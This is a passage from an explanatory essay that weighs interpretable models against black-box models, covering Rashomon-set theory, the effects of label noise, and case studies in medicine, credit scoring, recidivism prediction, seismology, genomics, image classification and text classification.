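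Semenova and colleagues therefore have a second version, which relies on distance instead of chance. Suppose every good model in the class has a simple neighbour, a model whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small amount δ. If a change that small can raise the error by at most θ, the best model's simple neighbour is in the Rashomon set. Two good models more than 2δ apart can't share a neighbour, so if the set contains 50 good models that far from one another, there are at least 50 different simple models of nearly the same quality. A loan officer could then choose among them on other grounds, such as which ones use the columns that are hardest to falsify.

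This version makes a strong assumption, that every good model has a simple model close to it. Suppose the simple models divide each input into three bands and make one prediction for each combination. With three inputs there are 27 combinations, which fit on a page. With ten inputs there are 59,049, so a model may be simple in the mathematical sense and still be impossible to read.

The size of the Rashomon set is hard to compute for most model classes. Semenova and colleagues estimated it by sampling decision trees, and found that where the Rashomon ratio was large, very different algorithms tended to perform about equally well. They suggest comparing algorithms as a quick check. If boosted trees, a network and logistic regression all score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a scorecard. Similar scores are only a hint, though, since the algorithms may all be missing the same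 pattern.

### What noise has to do with it

A large Rashomon set would explain the ties, but that raises the question of why the set should be large in the first place. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*, Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin (2023) trace it to random noise in the outcomes and to what analysts do about it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next.
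2. Because of this variation, flexible models do well on the training data and worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices the drop on validation data and switches to a simpler class, such as trees with four levels instead of ten.
4. In the simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total, so the Rashomon ratio is higher.

Noise also brings models closer together within a fixed class. Suppose chance reverses each borrower's outcome with probability ρ, whatever the borrower's characteristics. A model with an error of e before the reversals is now wrong in two ways. It may have been wrong with no reversal, or right with one:

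new error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The difference in error rate between any two models therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If a black box misclassifies 4% of borrowers, a scorecard misclassifies 8%, and ρ is 20%, their error rates become 22.4% and 24.8%, and the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. With a margin of 3 points, the scorecard moves from outside the Rashomon set to inside it. The bank would also need nearly three times as many test loans to detect the gap, even if it tests both models on the same loans.

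A tie on noisy records is good evidence for the scorecard if the reversals are real events, but weak evidence if they are clerical errors. Nobody could have predicted real events, such as a reliable borrower losing her job, so the bank will experience the smaller gap. With clerical errors, the scorecard still misjudges twice as many actual borrowers as the black box, and the errors only make the gap look smaller.

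The INSEAD article also gives noise as a reason to prefer simple models. It cites Morgan Stanley analysts who found that simple trading rules worked well on very noisy financial data. Noise may also explain part of the difference between classification and regression on TabArena. A yes-or-no outcome contains less information about each case than a number does, so a flexible model has less to learn from. This is only a guess, since nobody has measured the noise in those datasets and compared it with the EBM's losses.

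### Where the argument stops

The Rashomon set is relative to a class of models. If F is the class of decision trees with up to seven levels, a large set suggests that some short tree is nearly as good as the best seven-level tree. It gives no evidence about how well a foundation model would perform, because foundation models aren't in F. To include one, the bank would have to choose a much larger class, and good models might then be a tiny share of it.

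Rudin bases her version of the argument on the condition that no algorithm dominates. That was a fair description of tabular data when she wrote in 2018, but it fits less well now, at least for small and medium-sized tables. On many datasets where the gap between an EBM and boosted trees was small, foundation models have since made clearly better predictions. The earlier models were close on those datasets partly because they shared the same shortcomings, not because they had reached the limit set by noise.

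Even where a simple model exists, the argument doesn't show how to find it, and the search can be slow. The four steps about noise also depend on analysts switching to simpler model classes when flexible models overfit. Analysts who use a foundation model may not need to switch, because its training on many other tables makes it less likely to fit noise.

The theory therefore gives a reason to look for a simple model but can't show that one exists for a particular bank. General properties of the dataset can't reliably show this either, since they were poor predictors of the best method for Billa and colleagues in classification and for Herre and colleagues on TabArena. The bank has to run the comparison, and foundation models have at least made the black-box side quick to run. TabPFN-3 takes about five seconds per 1,000 rows to train. If it beats an EBM and boosted trees by more than the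 bank's margin, the data contain a pattern that the other two missed, and the analysts can look for a column that would capture it. If all three tie, it is worth searching for a shorter model.

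## Results in medicine, credit, criminal justice and science

A hospital or bank can't predict from a benchmark average which kind of model will perform better on its own data, so people on both sides of the dispute also cite individual applications. These make it easier to see what information each model received and whether it was fitted properly.

### Logistic regression in clinical studies

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. Of these, 58 reported usable AUCs, which gave 282 comparisons.

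The reviewers checked each comparison for five sources of bias. One was unclear or faulty validation, such as tuning on the test data. The other four were differences in how a study treated the models it compared: whether it selected columns in advance, how it handled continuous columns such as age, which columns each model could use, and whether it adjusted for rare outcomes. A comparison counted as low-risk only if it was clearly free of all five.

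To average the results, they converted each AUC to ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), a scale with no upper limit. The last column of the table shows the average lead converted back to AUC, for a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Number | Lead of machine learning (95% interval) | Machine-learning AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.794 |
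| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.808 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.750 |

Machine learning's advantage came entirely from the comparisons with a high risk of bias. But the low-risk result doesn't show that the two approaches are equivalent. For a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75, the interval allows an average machine-learning AUC from 0.715 to 0.782. Both limits are more than 0.03 away from 0.75, well outside the bank's margin of 0.01.

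The review also provides very little evidence about deep learning, since 22 of its 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. The machine-learning group included single decision trees, which are often readable but did worse than the other methods and lowered the group's average. The five checks didn't cover tuning, and for the most common algorithms, at least half of the studies didn't make clear how they had chosen the hyperparameters. Most studies also put little effort into fitting logistic regression, and only seven investigated whether a variable such as age had a nonlinear effect. The low-risk comparisons were therefore even-handed, but many probably compared two poorly fitted models.

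### Blood clots at Vanderbilt

Ko, French and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, avoided several of these problems. They predicted which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would develop a blood clot in hospital, which happened in about one admission in a hundred. Every model could use the same 82 columns of data. They trained the models on 132,330 admissions from 2018 to 2020 and tested them on 62,546 later ones, just as a hospital would apply a trained model to new patients.

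| Model | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | Patients flagged | Share of clots caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.894 | 0.983 | 6,508 | 69.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.971 | 5,911 | 67.0% |
| Deep network | 0.890 | 0.880 | 5,465 | 64.0% |
| Random forest | 0.886 | 0.951 | 8,696 | 71.0% |

A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, so the deep network overestimated risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk patients. The last two columns show the results if doctors consider treatment for everyone with a predicted risk above 2%. The network would then flag 1,043 fewer patients than logistic regression but miss about 43 more of the 864 clots. An average of all four models had the highest AUC, 0.900.

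This is good evidence that logistic regression was adequate for this task, with two reservations. First, the team had already built a logistic regression for the same purpose, and it chose the 82 columns partly because earlier research had linked them to clots. A network has less to learn when experts have already picked the relevant columns. Second, Ko and colleagues say that their machine-learning methods put more emphasis on the rare outcome than standard logistic regression does. If they reweighted the cases for only one type of model, this would distort that model's predicted risks, and Christodoulou and colleagues would count it as a source of bias.

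A formula with 82 columns is also hard for a doctor to understand. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a more readable alternative, GroupFasterRisk, which extends the FasterRisk method for building scorecards. One of its scores predicts deaths in intensive care from 15 variables, assigning points based on the range each value falls in. GroupFasterRisk's designers report that its scores perform as well as black-box models, but they were testing their own method.

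### Models pretrained on patient records

The studies described so far gave each model one row per patient. A hospital's records contain much more, including every diagnosis, prescription and laboratory result with its date. Since about 2020, researchers have trained networks on these histories roughly as they train language models on text. They first train the network to predict missing or future events in millions of histories. They then adapt it to a task such as predicting readmission, which takes far fewer labelled patients. Simple models need someone to turn the history into columns first, usually by counting how often each event occurred.

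Results on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of patient records, depend on the task. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces the leaderboard scores for CLMBR, an early pretrained model, and for conventional models that use counts. The table gives average AUCs.

| Type of task | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, intensive care, long stays | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| New diagnoses | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |

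CLMBR was far ahead at predicting events around a hospital stay, but logistic regression was best at predicting new diagnoses. For coeliac disease, logistic regression scored 0.758 and CLMBR scored 0.557.

Better input columns can change this result. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) grouped detailed codes into 388 broader categories, such as "ischaemic heart diseases", and counted each category separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They tested eight outcomes on EHRSHOT, using each patient's earliest prediction date. Models based on these counts had the best AUC on five outcomes, CLMBR on none, and a pipeline of language models that first summarised each patient's history on the other three. Gao and colleagues recommend the count-based models partly for their interpretability. However, the models were LightGBM and TabPFN, so a person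 can read the input columns but can't follow how the models combine them.

Comet, from Microsoft, Yale and the health records company Epic, had far more training data than CLMBR. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on the histories of 118 million patients. To predict an event, Comet generates dozens of possible futures for a patient and counts how many include it. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained for each task, although it did worse at predicting the diagnoses that followed treatment for high cholesterol.

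This comparison was probably unfair to the simple models. Comet represents a laboratory result as two tokens, one for the test and one for which tenth of the usual range the result falls in. Every test shares the same set of range tokens. The team gave logistic regression and XGBoost only a count of each token, which doesn't record which result belongs to which test. The counts could show that a patient had had a blood-sugar test and that some result was in the top tenth, but not that the blood sugar was high. XGBoost also ran with largely fixed settings. However, a transformer that the team trained separately for each task, with the order of events and the links between tests and results intact, was generally weaker than XGBoost. So Comet's pretraining may matter more than the extra information in its input.

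*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each combination of test and result range its own column, so that logistic regression and XGBoost get the values too. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), by contrast, follows the Comet team's protocol for its simple models. Its transformer outperformed both logistic regression and XGBoost on six of eight outcomes. The largest gap was for a group of bone-marrow disorders, where the transformer scored 0.71 and logistic regression scored 0.60. If the protocol again separated results from their tests, part of that gap comes from how the columns were built.

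Large gaps may also arise because the competing models were badly fitted. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a model with 2.4 billion parameters predicted lung cancer with an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.873 for LightGBM and 0.705 for XGBoost. LightGBM and XGBoost usually perform similarly, so such a large difference between them suggests that something was wrong with the XGBoost run. The comparison didn't include an interpretable model.

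### Where the deep model clearly won

The most convincing result in favor of a deep model comes from Columbia University, in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) pretrained six health-record models on the university hospital's data, which cover about 6.7 million patients, and tested them on 14 tasks. They repeated this with fewer tasks on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from Boston.

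The team built a strong conventional baseline. They fitted logistic regression and boosted trees, each with two sets of columns, one of which included counts, minimums and maximums over several time periods. They tuned the hyperparameters and used the best of the four models for each task. A record model that beat this baseline therefore also beat logistic regression.

MOTOR, one of the six, had an average AUC rank of 1.79 out of seven at Columbia, compared with 3.57 for the best conventional model. On MIMIC-IV the ranks were 1.33 and 4.33. Ranks don't show how large a lead is, but *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* gives some indication. It reports that MOTOR predicted several cancers, including breast, lung and pancreatic cancer, better three years ahead than XGBoost did one year ahead.

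Unlike the other five models, MOTOR is pretrained to predict how long it will be until each of about 8,000 medical codes next appears in a patient's record. To do this well, it has to use the timing of earlier events, and reducing a history to counts discards most of that timing. Jeanselme and colleagues think the pretraining task is a likely reason for MOTOR's success, but they note that the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

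MOTOR and the other record models also benefit from pretraining on the records of many patients. Their advantage over conventional models was greatest when a task had only 100 labelled patients, and it often shrank as the number rose to 100,000. A hospital that wants to predict a condition with few confirmed cases has the most to gain, as long as the condition is not too rare in the records. For two diseases that affected fewer than 1% of patients, the record models did little better than the conventional ones, perhaps because they had learned little about such uncommon events in pretraining.

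At Columbia, MOTOR's predicted risks were also less well calibrated than the best conventional model's, with an average rank of 4.71 compared with 3.00. These models may have to be trained on site. Another patient-record model, pretrained at Stanford, did worse at Columbia than both the version pretrained there and the conventional models. The two hospitals' records differ greatly, averaging 118 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford.

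In the main tests, every record model ended in a logistic regression, but its inputs were 768 numbers from the network that a doctor can't interpret. The simple last step therefore doesn't make the whole model interpretable, as with KernelICL and XNNTab.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public contest for explainable models. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 variables from credit reports. Contestants had to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, and to explain the predictions. About half of the borrowers fell behind.

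A team led from Duke University, which included Rudin, decided not to build a black box. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team gives as one reason that each of the 23 columns already had a clear meaning. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the finished model, which works in three steps:

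1. It replaces each column with a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as "external risk estimate below 64", "below 71" and "below 76". Each condition that applies adds points. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all of them and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. The last number applies to anyone whose estimate is on file. Because the other numbers can't be negative, a better estimate never raises the predicted risk.
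2. It sorts the columns into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. A small logistic regression turns the points in each group into a risk of default.
3. A final logistic regression combines the ten risks into one.

Chen and colleagues compared the model with others using ten-fold cross-validation. They ran the other models twice, once on the original columns and once on the yes-or-no conditions. These are some of the AUCs:

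| Model | Original columns | Yes-or-no conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model | | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 0.750 | 0.792 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

How the columns were prepared mattered more than whether the model was readable or a black box. On the original columns, XGBoost led logistic regression by 0.011. With the conditions, the two were level and the Duke model was slightly ahead. A version of the Duke model without the ten groups scored 0.805, so the groups make the model easier to explain but hardly affect its accuracy.

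The black boxes could probably have done better. A random forest should normally beat a single tree, but here it scored lower on both sets of columns. XGBoost finds its own thresholds, so supplying them in advance shouldn't raise its score by 0.018. Both results suggest that the black boxes were poorly tuned. The team's significance tests also treat the ten folds as independent, which makes small leads look more certain than they are. Better-tuned black boxes might therefore have finished slightly ahead. But the best models of very different kinds all scored close to 0.80, so a conventional black box is unlikely to have won by much.

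The Duke team received a special recognition award, and an IBM team won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. IBM's model consists of two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's account of the software behind the entry, the model was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. For a lender, that difference would mean about 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. FICO's judges gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what each model would predict. Correct answers counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%, so this part of the contest rewarded simplicity, not accurate prediction of defaults.

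The five-line FasterRisk scorecard described earlier uses the same data and also fits on a card. Unlike IBM's two rules, it gives each borrower a probability, which a lender can use to move its cut-off or set interest rates.

### Comparisons with COMPAS

Simple models can match the accuracy of COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

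Rudin (2018) presents a short rule list and reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same kind of records. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else.

Neither comparison was even, because the simple models learned from defendants in the county where the researchers tested them, while COMPAS was an existing product that had not been fitted to those records. The researchers also had to turn its ten-point score into a yes-or-no prediction. More importantly, COMPAS is secret but is not a deep network. Beating it shows that courts don't need to buy a secret formula to get this level of accuracy, but not that an interpretable model can match the best black box.

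Dressel and Farid's other result is more relevant to that question. They trained a support vector machine, a black-box method that can capture curved effects and combinations of columns, on seven columns from the same records. It predicted correctly for 65.2% of defendants, so the extra flexibility didn't help. This is only one black box, but the low scores for every method suggest the records contain little information about who will be arrested. An arrest also depends on where the police patrol, so a model could predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

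### Aftershocks

In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding area into cells and gave the network 12 numbers per cell, all calculated from the change in stress the earthquake caused. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes the network as having six hidden layers of 50 units each. It had 13,451 adjustable parameters. Its AUC was about 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a traditional stress formula, so it seemed to have found a pattern that geologists had missed.

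In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019), Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo then got the same AUC with a logistic regression that had two parameters, a weight and an intercept. Its only input was the logarithm of the sum of the sizes of the stress changes in a cell, ignoring their direction. Replacing the calculated stress with two measured quantities, the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault had slipped, raised the AUC to 0.86.

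The comparison was fair because both models predicted the same aftershocks from the same kind of data. The result makes sense because stress changes are largest near the fault, where most aftershocks also occur, so any number that falls with distance from the fault will rank the cells well. Mignan and Broccardo present their regression as a reformulation of results from 2017, so a good simple alternative existed before the deep network did. Deep learning could still be useful in seismology. This network received 12 numbers that people had already calculated, and one that learned from raw recordings might find patterns that these numbers leave out.

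### Gene perturbation

Biologists can switch individual genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory, so researchers have built large neural networks, some pretrained on data from millions of cells, to predict these changes.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such foundation models and two other deep networks in *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines*. For experiments that changed two genes at once, the simple baseline added up the effects of changing each gene alone. If one change raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and the other lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. None of the deep models was more accurate than this baseline. For genes that were not changed in the training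 data, none was consistently better than a simple linear model or than predicting the average effect of the changes in that data.

Miller and colleagues (2025) replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that common measures of error hardly distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. As an invented example, suppose that changing a gene affects 50 of 5,000 other genes by 2 units each. A model that predicts no change has an average squared error of 50 × 2²/5,000 = 0.04. A model that identifies all 50 affected genes, but is off by 0.2 units on each of the 5,000, has the same error (0.2² = 0.04), though a biologist would find it far more useful. When Miller and colleagues used measures that give more weight to the genes that respond, deep models beat the average prediction.

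The reply answers only part of the criticism. The average prediction is the same whichever gene the biologist changes, so beating it shows that a deep model has learned something specific to the gene. The sum of two known effects is a stronger baseline because it differs for every pair of genes. To show the value of a deep model, a team would need to beat that sum, or a well-fitted linear model, on a measure that both sides accept beforehand. Both papers date from 2025, so they don't show how newer models would perform.

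### When the complex model wins

In most of these cases where a simple model performed about as well as a complex one, people had already turned the raw data into a small set of meaningful columns. Vanderbilt's researchers chose 82 columns with known medical links to clots, FICO supplied 23 credit measures, and seismologists calculated the stress in each cell. The simple models did worst against networks that used long, time-stamped histories and had been trained on data from millions of other patients. Even there, the size of the gap depended on the columns. Gao and colleagues' regrouped counts gave better results than CLMBR, though the models trained on those counts were black boxes.

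This pattern is less certain than it looks, because the cases are not a random sample. The aftershock and COMPAS studies became well known because a tiny model did surprisingly well. Studies in which a deep network beats logistic regression by the expected amount attract less attention. Most of the simple models' successes were also in comparisons with older black boxes. Neither the Vanderbilt study nor the FICO comparison included tabular foundation models, which now lead the general benchmarks.

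The FICO result is a good guide for the bank if the bank has a table of credit measures like the one in the contest. If the bank also has years of dated transactions for millions of customers, its problem is closer to Columbia's, and it should compare a network trained directly on the transactions with a scorecard whose columns include recent trends as well as totals.

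## Results on images and text

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and unlike the columns in the bank's table, none of them means anything alone. The same pixel can show a bird's wing in one photo and a leaf in the next. A logistic regression gives each pixel a fixed weight, so if the bird moves ten pixels to the left, every weight applies to a different part of it. A GAM also fails because it has one curve per pixel. Text has the same problem at the level of letters, since the presence of an *r* doesn't indicate whether a review is favourable.

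A useful model therefore needs features that combine many raw inputs, and researchers used to design these by hand. One approach described small patches of a picture with a fixed formula called SIFT, sorted the patches into types known as "visual words", and counted how many there were of each type. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best entry with hand-designed features left the right answer out of its top five guesses for 26.2% of the photographs, compared with 15.3% for a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that learned its features from the photographs. Both models were far too large for a person to read, so the gap reflects the benefit of learned features and doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

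Readable image models now usually rely on a deep network to learn the features, and only their last stage is readable. Some of the tabular methods described earlier work the same way. The natural baseline is the same feature-learning network, or backbone, with an ordinary last stage.

### Prototype networks

The bird-recognition network from Rudin's group is called ProtoPNet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, describe how it sorts photographs into 200 species in three steps:

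1. The backbone turns the photo into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one area of the photo.
2. The network compares these cells with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten per species. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a real training photo, such as a sparrow's head. The network finds the cell closest to each prototype and gives it a similarity score.
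3. It multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and converts the totals to probabilities.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant. The score is close to zero for a distant match and large for a near one. For one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head scored 3.954 against a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others. With those weights, the two scores alone would give the clay-coloured sparrow 3.23 points and Brewer's sparrow −0.53. Training later adjusts the weights.

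Chen and colleagues report that their prototype models are about as accurate as the same backbones without prototypes, losing at most 3% accuracy on one set of car photographs. *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) repeats the comparison with three backbones, in a project that combines images with genetic data, and reports accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Backbone | Ordinary last stage | Prototypes |
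|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| VGG-16 | 70.1% | 72.4% |

The two columns have almost the same average. But the most accurate model, DenseNet-161 without prototypes, scores 3.5 points higher than the best prototype network.

The bigger doubt is whether people can follow the comparisons, because the network may treat a prototype and a patch as similar when they don't look alike to a person. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations answered 51.5% of questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy was 62.1% with a new version that illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. In a study with 15 participants, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes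 were totally useful for identifying the class.

There are also many prototypes to check. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added misleading patches to training photos of birds, then examined the 1,509 prototypes of a network that had overfitted to the patches. Of these, 27 clearly showed only the patches. This supports Caruana's argument, because inspecting the model revealed the fault, but at a minute per prototype the inspection would take about 25 hours.

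### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model identifies named concepts in a picture and predicts the answer from them. To classify a bird, a network first scores the photo on concepts such as "yellow belly" or "hooked bill". A second model, often a weighted sum, predicts the species from only those scores. If the network gets the belly colour wrong, an ornithologist can correct that score, and the prediction will change to reflect it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports errors comparable to those of ordinary networks, but training requires people to label the concepts in the pictures.

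Newer versions avoid the labelling by using a language model to suggest the concepts and a vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, to score how well each concept fits a picture. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared such bottlenecks with an ordinary weighted sum on the same backbone, using SAIL and SigLIP as the vision-language models.

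| Task | Backbone | Concept scores from | No bottleneck | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 kinds of place | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| 100 kinds of object | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| 100 kinds of object | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 100 kinds of object | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from 12 points to less than half a point. Moving from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder, a better backbone, cuts the loss from 1.2 points to 0.4. As a share of the bottleneck model's errors, however, the loss hardly changes, from 12% to 11%, because the better backbone also makes far fewer mistakes.

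The more serious objection is that concept scores can carry information that their names don't describe. Many recent models compute concept scores as weighted sums of features, and class scores as weighted sums of concept scores. The two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so training can make the concepts stand for anything that helps classification. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, models of this type still classified over 85% of the objects correctly.

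They tried to fix the flaw by adding a nonlinear step before the concepts. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But the model was still right more than half the time with meaningless strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes, so much of the hidden information was evidently still getting through.

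Another test for whether concept scores carry extra information is to round them to 0 or 1. If the "yellow belly" score reflects only whether the bird has a yellow belly, 1 or 0 should be nearly as useful as 0.83 or 0.12. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) found that rounding substantially lowered an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy on bird photographs. The decimals may have carried information about the species, but rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as when the belly is blurry.

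*AnyBottle* (October 2026) describes a bottleneck that selects a small set of concepts without human labels. The bottleneck matched its black-box teacher on most of six datasets and came within two points on the others, which included skin lesions. Since a bottleneck can score well with meaningless concepts, such a result is convincing only if the concepts also pass tests with random substitutes and with people.

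### Mammograms

Rudin's group has also built interpretable final stages for networks that analyze medical images. Mirai is a black-box network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) keeps Mirai's feature-learning layers but replaces everything after them with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The model finds the place where the two differ most and bases the risk on the size of that difference. A radiologist can look at the same place and judge whether the difference matters.

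On records from 81,824 patients, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. Within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. Making the model readable lowered the AUC by 0.05 in both cases, five times the margin that the bank in the earlier examples would accept. The comparison isolates the effect of readability fairly well, because the two models share the same layers up to the last stage. AsymMirai gives the radiologist a location to check, but not the reason the network treats the two areas as different.

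Interpretable models lose less accuracy in other medical cases. On chest X-rays, a variant of ProtoPNet was 87.3% accurate, compared with 88.5% for its unconstrained counterpart, according to *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024).

### Classifying text by counting words

Words are easier to work with than pixels because many of them mean something by themselves. The standard simple method counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in a document, then fits a logistic regression to the counts. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) still uses it as his first baseline for every text classification problem. Its main weakness is ignoring word order, so "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" produce identical counts. Counting pairs of adjacent words as well recovers some of the order.

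Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared word-count models with five open language models, including LLaMA 3.1, on 22 datasets. They trained the language models further on each task. The table gives macro F1 scores for the better of two linear models and the best language model.

| Task | Average words per text | Linear model | Language model |
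|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts by field (WOS-5736) | 201 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Newsgroup posts by topic (20NG) | 96 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| News stories by section (AGNews) | 37 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 132 | 94.9 | 99.4 |
| Sentences from film reviews, good or bad (SST2) | 19 | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| Questions by type (TREC) | 10 | 68.8 | 96.1 |

The gap is smallest when the task is to identify the topic of a fairly long text. A post about hockey contains many words that posts about medicine don't, so word order matters little. A single sentence about a film contains few words that indicate sentiment, and one "not" can reverse their meaning. Excluding three large collections, the average gap across the study's datasets is about 9 points for the 11 topic tasks and 15 for the eight sentiment tasks. The gap was also 16 points on web pages averaging 209 words, so text length doesn't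 fully explain it.

Cunha and colleagues tried four or ten settings for each linear model but kept the language models' settings fixed, so the language models might have done even better with tuning. But the language models' pretraining data may have included some of these public test texts. The language models were about 590 times slower on average, counting both training and use.

The linear model comes closer to deep learning on whole film reviews than on single sentences. *Additional Experiments Classifying the Sentiment of 50k IMDB Movie Reviews* reports 88.9% accuracy for a logistic regression, compared with 90.9% for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 95.1% for a large version of its 2024 successor, ModernBERT. The logistic regression therefore made more than twice as many mistakes as ModernBERT. It had overfitted, scoring 99.8% on its training data, so a stronger penalty might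 have helped.

Specialised tasks can depend largely on vocabulary. *Baszta* (2026) describes a filter for harmful Polish text. Logistic regression scored 0.868 on this task and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.911, but on text from a different source their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) cites a study that also found linear models comparable for specialised text, and cheaper.

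These linear models are readable only in a limited sense. The newsgroup data have 97,401 terms, and the model can have a weight for each term under each of 20 topics. A person can look up the weight of "goalie" but can't read the whole model. None of these comparisons limited the vocabulary to a size that a person could check, so they probably understate how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can read in full.

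### Language models built to be readable

Generating text is much harder than classifying it, because the model has to choose each word from tens of thousands. A few groups have tried to build models that make these choices in a way people can follow.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went furthest towards full readability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the usual design for language models, on Python code and forced most connection strengths to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, they then deleted every part of the model that the task didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

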